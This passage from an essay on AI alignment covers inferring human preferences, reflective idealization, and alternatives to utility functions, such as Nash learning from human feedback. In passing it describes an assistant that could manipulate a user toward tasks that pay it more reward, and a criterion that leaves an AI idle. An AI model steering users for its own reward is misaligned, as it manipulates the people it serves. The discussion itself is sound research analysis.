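This problem is general. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behavior and includes all her skill, biases and lapses. Together, R and p produce her policy π = p(R), which is what she would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the AI already knows the whole policy, so watching her for longer can't help.

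Many pairs produce the same policy. These five all fit a smoker who says she wants to quit:

| Pair | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Health, and some pleasure | Plans ahead but gives in to cravings |
| Fully rational | To do exactly what she does | Picks whatever she wants most |
| Fully anti-rational | To avoid exactly what she does | Picks whatever she wants least |
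| Indifferent | Nothing | Acts as she does whatever she wants |
| Sensible, reversed | Illness, and no pleasure | Aims for the opposite of what she wants, with the same lapses |

Any reward fits her behavior, because some planner would produce that behavior whatever the reward was. An AI that can't rule out any reward has no safe action. If it must either buy her cigarettes or refuse, each choice could be the worst possible one. Tossing a coin only halves the worst-case loss, and a theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work shows that no strategy can guarantee a smaller loss.

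### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program for a pair can also produce her policy, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more instructions then turn the policy into the rational, anti-rational or indifferent pair. So in any reasonable programming language, these three are almost as simple as the simplest pair. The reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs.

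They prove this, but they only conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the shortest. Their main reason is that the sensible pair, unlike the others, has to specify how biased she is in every situation, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for wine and how much it changes what she will pay for chocolate.

The conjecture could be false. Her behavior is complicated too, and the shortest program that produces it might combine real wants with real biases. The sensible pair would then be as short as any, though its reverse would be only two minus signs longer. If those took ten bits, and each extra bit halved a pair's probability, the shorter pair would be about a thousand times as likely. But nothing guarantees that the sensible pair is the shorter one, and a powerful AI that served the reversed pair would be catastrophic.

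### Adding assumptions about what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which no observation can supply, but they don't think this makes the task hopeless.

A few obvious assumptions might be enough to identify the right reward. Commenting on Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a reader described making a sandwich with a kitchen knife. He could have hurt himself with the knife instead, so if we assume he acted sensibly, we can rule out the reversed reward. Armstrong replied that each such example removes some rewards but leaves many others, and that supplying enough examples amounts to writing the right reward by hand.

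Both seem partly right. The knife example rules out the worst candidates, and an AI that never pursues a reversed reward is far safer than one that might. But no such example helps with the $45 case, because sensible people disagree about whether the weighting is a mistake. *The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further, arguing that assuming human values take the form of a utility function is already "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice".

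### Looking beyond choices

Asking the smoker what she wants doesn't solve the problem by itself. Her policy includes everything she would say, so all five pairs also predict that she will say she wants to quit. Her answer counts as evidence only if the AI assumes that people usually try to tell the truth about what they want.

Examining how a person reaches a decision could reveal more about what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. Her algorithm differs between the two cases, so someone who could read it could tell what she wanted. They would need to know what each part of the algorithm represents, which is much harder to work out for a brain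 than for labelled computer code.

Even fully understanding an agent's algorithm may not be enough to determine its reward. Armstrong's essay describes an agent whose entire algorithm is to press one button until an outsider flips a switch, then press another button until the outsider flips it back. The switch could be interpreted as forcing the agent to act against its wishes, freeing it from a constraint, or changing what it enjoys, and each interpretation gives the agent a different reward.

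*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how behavior relates to reward from tasks where researchers already know the reward. For example, researchers could pay the woman for points in a game, see how she falls short of the best play, and allow for similar errors elsewhere. Economists do something similar when they study a player's beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a server who gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, which makes the server's beliefs easier to work out. The first method is promising for errors of skill, but it depends on the woman making the same kinds of error in the game as in the rest of her life, and nobody can check this where the reward is unknown.

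### Relying on shared human psychology

People attribute wants and mistakes to one another all the time, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behavior. Armstrong's essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* treats attributing preferences as instinctive.

An AI could learn these assumptions from human judgments. A model trained on large amounts of human writing has presumably learned many of them already, and would describe the smoker as wanting to be healthy. Treating those judgments as correct is itself a normative assumption, though a fairly modest one.

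But people disagree in the hard cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and other research in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values. People also disagree about the Allais problems, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. An AI can therefore use shared psychology to rule out the absurd rewards, but not to decide whether to take the $45.

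### The ambiguity that remains for a rational person

Even if the AI knows exactly how she plans, several reward functions may fit her behavior. This ambiguity is milder, and researchers have worked out its form. One source is potential shaping, which assigns any number Φ(s) to each situation s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is how much she values a reward one period later compared with now. Over any course of action, the additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting point. The value of every plan changes by the same amount, so her behavior doesn't change.

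*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) handles this by adding a condition that picks out one reward from all those that fit. The choice is a convention, like setting Amsterdam at 0 in the holiday example.

Uncertain outcomes are another reason different methods can recover different utility functions. Suppose a bus is on time half the time, and a woman walks to work because walking is worth 1.5 to her and the bus is worth 1 on average. We can't tell from her behavior whether a punctual bus is worth 2 and a late one 0, or whether each is worth 1.

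*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if people choose noisily in the standard way, and the AI's model of them is exactly right, these ambiguities are harmless because every reward that fits ranks all possible policies in the same order. If a person always picks the best option without any noise, their choices reveal less about their preferences. Someone who always orders dish A never reveals whether they prefer B or C, which matters when A sells out.

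The guarantee also covers only the world in which the AI observed her. If the city makes the bus fully punctual, the bus is worth 2 under the first reward function but still 1 under the second, so an AI using the first would put her on the bus and an AI using the second would let her walk. Watching her in many different environments can reduce this kind of ambiguity, but not the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because their AI already knows what she would do in every environment.

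### How small errors in the model affect the reward

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model changes the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if the AI misjudges only how noisy the person's choices are, it still recovers the right ranking of policies. But if it is wrong about her discount factor γ, or about how likely her actions are to have various effects, even a tiny error can produce a reward that is almost unrelated to the true one.

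For example, suppose the AI thinks her γ is 0.96 when it is really 0.95. If a reward function gives her 960 for sitting down on her living room sofa and takes away 1,000 when she gets up one period later, the AI will treat it as equivalent to one without either amount, because 960 − 0.96 × 1,000 = 0. If the AI later uses her actual γ of 0.95, the same amounts add 960 − 950 = 10 for each visit to the sofa. That may be worth more than anything she really cares about, and larger amounts would make the error larger.

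This is a worst case. An AI could avoid it by assuming that nobody gains 960 by sitting down, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might help. But the restriction must not rule out the true reward, and it is another assumption the AI can't infer from her behavior.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They also construct cases where a nearly correct model leads to a badly wrong reward, but only by altering the person's behavior at exactly the actions the AI observed. They prove that the average error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model if choices satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this requires that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch.

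They tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The AI had to infer from their play where the pad was. Players tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways, so a model that assumed near-perfect play misjudged the pad's position. The estimate steadily improved as the researchers made the model more like the players.

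Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data, which is usually false, and don't establish when log-concavity should hold. The game is also an unusually favorable test case because its reward was a single number that the researchers knew. They could tell which model was better partly because they knew where the pad was, whereas nobody has that kind of information about what a person wants from her life.

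Comparisons between chatbot answers raise the same problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that a rater may split her choices evenly because two answers are equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that is hard to notice. Suppose that on careful reflection she would score three answers A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0. But when comparing them, she picks A 60% of the time against either B or C, and picks B over C 88% of the time because C's flaw is obvious only beside B. If each pair comes up equally often, she picks B in 64% of its comparisons and A in 60%. The usual Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks B first, even though she picked the better answer most of the time in every pair.

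More choices of the same kind wouldn't correct this. Xing proves that any set of scores can fit the data if the AI is allowed to assume that the rater has some default tendency in each pair, such as favoring the longer answer. The rater's response times and eye movements could help show where she was paying attention, but the AI would need a model of those too.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) suggests giving less weight to comparisons where a bias is likely. This may well improve the result, but someone has to identify those comparisons. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning how to get what she wants. An AI that assumes only that she eventually does well may learn little about how she ranks the options she gives up. Assuming the standard form of noise in her choices gives better guarantees, but her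 choices would have exactly that form only if she knew the value of every action perfectly, which no learner does.

### Whether there is a rational agent inside

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that there has to be a utility function behind a person's behavior. They criticize economists who treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. They argue that this "purification" treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices, and they see no psychological basis for believing that this agent exists. Thoma (2020) calls the argument "a powerful critique".

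Students offered an average of $56 or $16 for the same keyboard, depending on their social security digits. To purify a student's offer, an AI would ask what she would have paid without this anchor. That question has an answer if she has an inner rational agent. But she can follow every rule of logic and probability and still have no particular price in mind, in which case there is no unanchored price for the AI to find.

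The objection doesn't apply to every correction. If a diner orders the wrong dish because the menu swapped two names, anyone would call that a mistake without having to posit an inner agent. Defenders of purification have also denied that they are committed to such an agent. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), their reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticize.

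*The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which is about reasoning well, from structural rationality, which is about having attitudes that fit together. If purified preferences only have to be structurally rational, they can be a standard for judging a person's choices without being the preferences of a rational agent inside her.

This avoids the inner agent, but it makes it harder to defend the claim that a person's utility function is unique, because preferences can be made coherent in many ways. The functions with a = 0.76 and a = 0.95 are both coherent, and so is one that values the keyboard at $56 or at $16. If there were an inner agent, the right function would be hers, but without one we need a criterion other than coherence to choose between them.

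### When the choice of function matters

An AI doesn't always need to know which function is right. In the opening example, suppose the evidence shows that the woman does weight probabilities. An AI that keeps her weighting values the gamble at $40 for her, and one that corrects it values the gamble at about $48. Both would choose the gamble over a sure $30 and a sure $60 over the gamble. They disagree only when the sure amount is between $40 and about $48, where a wrong choice costs her at most about $8 by either standard.

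The same disagreement can cost her a lot of money in other choices. The formula gives a 1% chance a weight of about 5.5%. If the formula and her utility function still hold for larger prizes, a 1% chance of $10,000 is worth about $470 to her with her weighting and about $77 without it. An AI that included her weighting would pay $300 for that ticket, and one that left it out would refuse. An AI could learn from many small choices where the two functions agree, and then use one of them for a large choice where they don't.

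*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar 2021 result from economics for models that leave the reward uncertain. Some predictions about new situations are the same for every reward that fits the data, while others depend on which reward the modeler assumes. Before it acts, an AI can check whether its choice depends on the utility function by finding the best option under each candidate. If the same option is best under all of them, the AI doesn't need to know which function is the person's.

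The check works only after the AI has narrowed the candidates. If it keeps the smoker's reversed reward, the candidates will conflict on nearly everything, and her behavior can't rule that reward out. The AI has to assume that she isn't aiming at the opposite of what she wants, which is easy to accept. It may also have to assume either that her weighting of probabilities is a mistake or that it isn't. Two AIs with the same evidence about her can then buy different things with her money because they made different assumptions.

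## Defining the target by what the person would want after reflection

Designers could ask whether the woman herself would consider her weighting of probabilities a mistake if she knew more and had plenty of time to think, rather than deciding for her. This suggests another definition of alignment, on which the AI matches her idealized preferences, meaning what she would prefer with more information, better reasoning or longer reflection. Her actual preferences could then have gaps and cycles, as long as her idealized ones don't.

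Philosophers developed the idea to explain what is good for a person. A person can want something that is bad for her, as when she mistakes a glass of bleach for water and wants to drink it. What she would want if she were fully informed can also differ from what is good for her. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay by crazy88 and a co-author on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone going to the cinema. It is good for her to look up when the film starts, but a fully informed version of her wouldn't want to, because she would already know.

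### What each version improves

In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by making the better-informed self an advisor. The advisor knows everything about the person's mind, body, history and circumstances, and has unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. The key step, quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), is to ask the advisor "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" in A's actual situation. For example, an advisor who knows when the film starts can still want the person to look it up.

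Michael Smith's book *The Moral Problem* (1994) idealizes desires as well as beliefs. As Smith (2024) restates the test in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, the person must have no false beliefs or relevant gaps in her knowledge, and must vividly imagine what she wants. Her desires must also be suitably general and form a "maximally coherent and unified set". For example, someone who wants to help her pupils, her nephews and the children next door might find that a general desire to help children makes sense of all three desires, and then start to care about children she had ignored. Smith also required that everyone who reasoned this well end up with the same desires.

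The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a version for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his opening example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls A Fred's decision and B his "volition". A person's extrapolated volition is what he would want if he knew more, thought faster, were more the person he wished he were, and had grown up further in the company of others. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating people. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

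Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate everyone's wishes together. As Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* restates the proposal, the AI would act only to the extent that most people would predictably want the same things after extrapolation. Yudkowsky advised against starting with separate individuals, partly because programmers would have to decide permanently how those individuals' wishes interact. An AI that serves one person avoids that problem, but what she would come to want still depends on who is around her while she reflects, and someone has to choose those people.

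### What has to converge

For idealized preferences to supply a utility function, the following has to be true: for a given person, there is a utility function V such that her preferences would converge to V if she had enough time and resources to reflect. If V is to be her only target, this requires that

- her preferences eventually settle,
- the settled preferences satisfy the conditions for a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, and
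- every acceptable route of reflection leads to the same function, apart from its zero and unit.

Unlike Smith's account, this definition doesn't require different people to want the same things after reflection. Sobel (1999) argues in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith gives no good reason to require this. A person's projects can give her reasons to act even if an equally rational person wouldn't share them.

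The claim requires the versions of one person to agree in detail. Sobel distinguishes thin convergence, such as two people both wanting to listen to music, from thick convergence, such as both wanting to hear a particular Rolling Stones album very loud. Every reflective version of the woman choosing between teaching and carpentry might want a good life, but an AI can't pick her career from that. The versions would have to agree about each pair of options, and about how much risk to take to get the option they prefer.

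Reflection may make preferences more coherent, since people often remove a cycle in their preferences when someone shows it to them. But Savage kept his bets on Ellsberg's urns after he had seen that they violated expected utility, so a person may settle on preferences that no expected utility function represents. People can also become coherent in more than one way. Someone who would ruin a coat to save a drowning child, but wouldn't give the price of a coat to save a child abroad, could start giving the money or decide that distance matters.

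Smith now thinks that his 1994 account of what makes desires open to rational criticism was wrong, and that its route to a theory of value leads to "a dead end". He looks for a better answer in the nature of agency.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati argue that no one can have full information about every possible life from a single viewpoint. Some lives may be impossible to judge without living them, and living one can make a person unable to experience another without bias. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity. To appreciate both fully, an advisor would have to change so completely between them that no independent personality would remain to prefer one over the other.

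Sobel considers an advisor who lives each life in turn, forgets it before the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the advisor insane. Even a sane advisor might see the person's ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

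Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't prove that such an advisor is impossible, and that her objections apply only to *full* information. We could instead ask what the woman would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. Yudkowsky, in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, doubts that the advisor has to live the lives. An AI could use an abstract model of them. For example, it could know that heroin would make her crave heroin without treating the craving as a reason to give her any.

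These replies weaken the objection, especially for an AI that needs only a good estimate of what she would want. But they make it harder to defend the claim that reflection would lead her to a single set of preferences. Once the information is limited, designers have to decide how much she gets and in what form, and different decisions may lead to different preferences.

Yudkowsky suggests that the "better off dead" verdict comes from judging the person's life as a loss compared with the advisor's. An advisor with a consistent utility function over outcomes wouldn't make that comparison. This may be right, but it assumes that designers have already turned her inconsistent preferences into a utility function, which they were relying on reflection to do.

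### When the order of reflection matters

Suppose the woman spends a day in a school and a day in a workshop before choosing a career. Her leaning is a number that starts at 0 and is positive when she prefers teaching. The school day raises it by 2 and the workshop day lowers it by 2, but a day that goes against her current leaning has half the effect, because she judges it by what she has come to value.

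| | School first | Workshop first |
|---|---|---|
| After one day | 2 | −2 |
| After both days | 1 | −1 |
| After ten rounds in the same order | 10 | −10 |

The same experiences lead her to teaching if they come in one order and to carpentry if they come in the other. In either case, longer reflection makes her surer of her conclusion, and both conclusions are coherent.

The halving would be a bias, which ideal reflection would remove, if she were ignoring evidence about pay. But if the workshop has taught her to love working with wood, and the classroom then appeals to her less, she hasn't made an error. Removing the halving wouldn't give her a preference anyway, because with full weight on both days, her leaning returns to 0 in either order.

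At 0 she may be indifferent, or she may still be unable to compare the careers, since she doesn't learn how to weigh students against craft by learning more about the jobs. If equally well-informed versions of her disagree about two lives, it seems reasonable to call those lives incomparable for her.

Those who want a single answer could use a proposal that crazy88 and the co-author adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of a person, from different starting times and along different routes, and let some of them vote and trade in a parliament. This also answers another of Sobel's objections, that a person's outlook changes over time and her idealized selves may give conflicting advice.

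The parliament's decision depends on who has a seat. With one day of each kind, the two possible orders give each career one vote. If the designer adds a second workshop day, four of the six possible orders end at −3 and the other two at 0, so carpentry wins. The essay warns that if most routes drive a person mad, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". The decision also depends on the voting rule, which she would have to accept before the result could settle anything for her.

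### Whether she has to take the advice

Even if every way of reflecting led a person to the same wants, she might not care about what she would want after reflection. Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. In Norlin's example, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate wants her to.

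Railton's advisor could take the person's dislike of chocolate into account, but the definition doesn't say how. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an advisor who has learned to love fine wine. The advisor might not want the actual person to buy it, because she wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price. But this reasoning relies on a standard of what is good for her, which the advisor's wishes were supposed to define. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent has the same problem, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for her.

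The advisor also has to decide which of her preferences to indulge. Sobel cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. If the woman loves fashionable clothes and her advisor has stopped caring about them, the advisor could treat her love of them as a taste to satisfy or a habit to discourage.

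Shemmer also imagines an informed self who converts to a religion, which the information permits but doesn't require. To stop this self from imposing the conversion on the actual person, Shemmer requires that someone she has good reason to trust could, at least in principle, see why she should take the advice. This rules out some advice that is alien to her, but it doesn't settle the choice between teaching and carpentry, since a trusted friend could see the case for either. Shemmer concludes that the only workable reading of Railton's account clashes with ordinary ideas of well-being.

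Rosati accepts that an informed self can have authority if its viewpoint addresses the concerns that made the person seek a better view. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers another part of Rosati's argument by counting a person's ideals about who to become among the person's motivations, so that the idealization can take those ideals into account. This works well for Fred, who hopes to stop hating people. It is less clear whether it works for someone who likes being ambitious and sometimes wishes she weren't, because both attitudes are hers.

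The more reflection would change a person, the weaker her reason to defer to what she would want after it. Yudkowsky calls a volition short-distance if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it, and long-distance if she would find it incomprehensible. He thinks that among people, a friend's disagreement is final once the friend has heard the argument.

Designers can't avoid the problem by allowing only changes that preserve her values, because they were relying on reflection to find out what those values are. They could ask her which changes she would welcome, but she may be as undecided about that as about her career. They could ask an improved version of her only if they had already chosen the improvements.

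### What would count as evidence

A person can't go through two courses of reflection from the same starting point, because the first would change her. Researchers could randomly assign many people to groups that receive the same arguments and experiences in different orders, give their preferences time to settle, and compare the results. If the groups ended up with different preferences, the order must have affected some people. Matching results wouldn't rule out an effect, because the order could have pushed individuals in opposite directions. Stronger evidence that order doesn't matter would be a method that predicted each person's final preferences from her starting ones equally well for every order.

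The experiments described earlier test only parts of this. The students who reconciled their conflicting answers about investments all went through the same procedure. In the noise auctions, each group agreed on a price, but different groups settled on very different prices. This is evidence against treating agreement as convergence, though a few rounds of bidding don't amount to deep reflection. In the experiment on the sure-thing principle, each person read an argument for only one side. Giving everyone both arguments in a random order would be a more direct test.

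An AI could also simulate her reflection many times and measure how much the results vary, which Yudkowsky calls "spread". The measurement would be only as good as the AI's model of how she changes her mind. She could check the results that are close to her current views, but not the ones she finds incomprehensible.

### How far an AI could rely on reflection

Reflection gives a definite answer when it only corrects facts. Once someone opens the boxes, Fred will agree that he wanted box B, and any reasonable way of reflecting would lead him to the same conclusion. An AI can act on corrections like this without knowing whether he has a complete utility function.

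For larger choices, there is no good evidence that reflection leads to a unique function. If designers allow several routes of reflection, they get a set of possible results, some of which may have gaps. Designers decide which routes count, so their choices partly determine the set. The AI can avoid whatever all the results reject and leave the rest open. Yudkowsky's original rule, which he moved out of the AI's starting design before finishing the essay, was similar. It gave incomprehensible future selves much more power to stop an action than to demand one. If they valued cheesecake for no reason we could understand, the AI might protect existing cheesecakes but wouldn't fill people's lives with them. If different routes led to different good outcomes, Yudkowsky was content with any of them.

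Designers can get a single utility function only if they fix one procedure in advance and it ends in coherent preferences. The woman's reason for accepting the result then has to be how the procedure works, not that it found a utility function she already had. Her approval afterward is weak evidence that the designers chose a good procedure, since brainwashing could also make her approve. In the example, she would be happy with her career whichever day came first.

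## Rewriting the definition for people without a utility function

If a person has no utility function, no AI can be aligned with her under the utility-equivalence definition, however well it serves her. Idealizing her preferences helps only if reflection would give her a utility function. Several researchers have proposed changing the definition instead.

A replacement definition should give the AI a target even when a person's preferences contain gaps or cycles, or change over time. It should also specify what the AI should do when it has to choose, and it shouldn't be trivial to satisfy, for example by never doing anything. A proposal by Carroll and colleagues, described in Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026), fails this last requirement. It accepts any policy that is at least as good as inaction under every reward function the person might have. Inaction always passes that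 test, and Kanwal and Tran expect that an AI following it would often do nothing.

### Accepting small errors

The smallest change is to keep a utility function but require only that it work well enough for the decisions the AI will face. Suppose the AI picks whatever scores highest on some function û. We can measure the cost of each choice by the most the principal would pay to swap it for another available option. The AI is aligned to within $10 if none of its choices costs her more than $10. This definition doesn't require her to have a utility function, but she does need some idea of what a swap is worth to her.

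Many violations of decision theory cause only small losses by this measure. If someone's preferences among Tversky's five gambles run in a cycle, then whichever gamble she has, she would prefer another. But she probably wouldn't pay much to switch, because the gambles' average payouts are close. The size of the loss can also depend on the decision. An AI that misjudged whether a woman's probability weighting was a mistake could lose her at most about $8 on a 50% chance of $100, but hundreds of dollars on a 1% chance of $10,000.

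If the person does have a utility function u, and û is never off by more than δ for any option, then the AI's choice is at most 2δ worse than the best option. At worst, the AI overrates its choice by δ and underrates the best option by δ. A small average error doesn't guarantee this, because an AI that searches through many options will tend to pick ones that û overrates.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single scale for narrow tasks, but add that the AI's reach should also be limited, so that any damage from a badly learned function stays within the task. An assistant that handles many tasks and adds up its rewards across them has a reason to influence which tasks it gets. If it gets a reward of 10 for a grocery order and 2 for a travel plan, it does better by persuading the user to order groceries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an assistant that ranks outcomes within any given sequence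 of tasks but has no preference between sequences, though they say it is unclear how to build one at scale.

So approximate matching suits an AI that handles small, familiar decisions and can't choose which decisions it gets. It is less useful for choosing a career. The woman deciding between teaching and carpentry wouldn't pay to swap either job for the other, so neither choice costs her anything, and the AI picks whichever job happens to score higher on û. The tolerance must also be larger than the error in measuring costs. Social security digits shifted students' offers for a rare wine by $26, so a tolerance of $10 would be too small there.

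### Matching pairwise preferences with a mixture

An AI could instead match pairwise preferences, without giving each option a number. The woman whose AI orders lunch chose dish A over dish B 8 times in 10, B over C 7 times in 10, and C over A 6 times in 10. If the AI orders the same dish every day, there is another dish she usually prefers. But the AI can vary which dish it orders, and there is one mix of the three that no single dish beats on average.

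Let a, b and c be the shares of A, B and C in the mixture. A beats B by 30 percentage points more than an even split, B beats C by 20, and C beats A by 10. Each dish ties with the mixture when its wins and losses cancel:

- for A, 30b = 10c
- for B, 20c = 30a
- for C, 10a = 20b

So a = 2b and c = 3b. The shares must add up to 1, which gives A 1/3, B 1/6 and C 1/2.

| Dish | Against A (1/3) | Against B (1/6) | Against C (1/2) | Average |
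|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

C gets the most weight, although the ranking with the fewest contradictions puts it last. Each dish's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, and the largest margin is between A and B. Oddly, if she had chosen A over B 9 times instead of 8, A's share would fall from 33% to 29%, even though she would have shown a stronger preference for A over B.

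The mixture is also sensitive to small changes in her choices when she is nearly evenly split between two options. If she had split evenly between A and C, any mixture of those two with at least 40% A would be unbeaten. If she had chosen A over C 6 times in 10, the AI should order A every day. Changing two choices out of ten can therefore raise A's share from a third to 100%.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use this target to train language models. They first train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. They then look for a policy π, meaning a probability for each possible answer, that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

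π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

No other policy beats π* more than half the time. It is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In training, the language model plays against a blend of its current and initial versions, and the preference model supplies the reward.

An example shows how the result differs from ordinary reward learning. Suppose 32% of people prefer answer 2 to answer 1, 34% prefer 1 to 3, 34% prefer 3 to 2, and everyone is otherwise indifferent. A Bradley–Terry model scores answer 1 slightly higher than the others, so a system that maximizes the score always gives answer 1. At the equilibrium, the system gives answers 1 and 2 each 34% of the time, and answer 3 the other 32%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that in a summarization experiment, the method won 59.8% of comparisons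 with a model trained in the ordinary way, as judged by another language model.

Researchers are still developing the method. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) notes that preferences typically allow infinitely many equilibria, as they do when the woman splits evenly between A and C. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that a penalty for moving away from the initial model leaves only one. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that in standard versions of the method, the losses during learning can grow exponentially as this penalty weakens, and avoids this by making the model explore more. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images.

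*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) measures a policy's distance from equilibrium with a gap that is zero only at the equilibrium. Such a measure helps an AI that can't randomize among options. In the lunch example, each dish's strongest rival beats A 60% of the time, C 70% and B 80%, so an AI that had to order the same dish every day should order A.

In practice, the method can exclude the cyclic preferences that motivated it. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested a simplified version called Direct Nash Optimization. It scores each answer and trains on pairs whose scores are far apart, so the preferences it learns from can't form a cycle. Tsai and colleagues point out that this version doesn't inherit the theory's guarantees. After three rounds of training, a small Llama model's win rate against GPT-4o rose from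 32% to 45%, though GPT-4o had also rated the training answers and judged the results, which may have inflated the gain.

The mixture definition gives an AI a target whenever each pair of options has a choice rate, and an idle AI doesn't satisfy it. But the rates in Nash learning describe a population, which can have majority cycles even if every member's preferences are transitive. For one principal, the rates have to describe how her own choices vary, and the mixture then ignores why they vary. For example, Jim's advisor would then go to each of three meeting places a third of the time, although she wants whichever is nearest that day. Like Maurice's lottery, a mixture is also a poor answer to a choice a person makes only once, such as a career.

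### Leaving some comparisons open

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that an AI making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a utility function, because compelling ethical principles can't all fit one ranking. One of the examples comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Suppose the principal makes four judgments about possible populations:

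1. Happy, a population of very happy people, is at least as good as Vast, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.
2. Vast is at least as good as Unequal, which is the same size but has a few extremely happy people and many whose lives are slightly worse than those in Vast, though still worth living.
3. Unequal is at least as good as Happier, which contains only the lucky few, each a little less happy. Adding worthwhile lives and making everyone else happier can't make things worse.
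4. Happier is better than Happy, because it has the same number of people and they are all better off.

Together, these four judgments imply that Happy is better than itself. Eckersley suggests that the AI leave some of the comparisons open. Leaving only one open isn't enough, because if the AI has no view on whether Happy or Vast is better, the other three judgments still imply that Vast is. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in any such cycle must be left open.

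The AI could also assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every ranking contradicts at least one of the four judgments, so the judgments' probabilities of being contradicted add up to at least 100%, and at least one judgment has a 25% or greater chance of being contradicted. In a cycle of n judgments, at least one has a chance of 1/n or more.

For people whose preferences have gaps, we can define a match this way: the AI should prefer one option to another exactly when the principal does. A set of utility functions can represent such preferences, but the definition doesn't need such a set. The definition isn't trivial, because an AI that ranks nothing doesn't meet it. But if the principal's preferences contain a cycle, the AI has to give up some of them, and Eckersley's theorem doesn't determine which.

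The proposal is weakest on what an AI should do when two options are unranked. Eckersley suggests, among other things, doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random or searching for something clearly better, but concedes that none of these is ideal. Probabilities allow a more definite rule, under which the AI takes the option most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise asks. But the natural way to read these probabilities is as the AI's uncertainty about a correct ranking, and the woman may have no ranking of the two careers.

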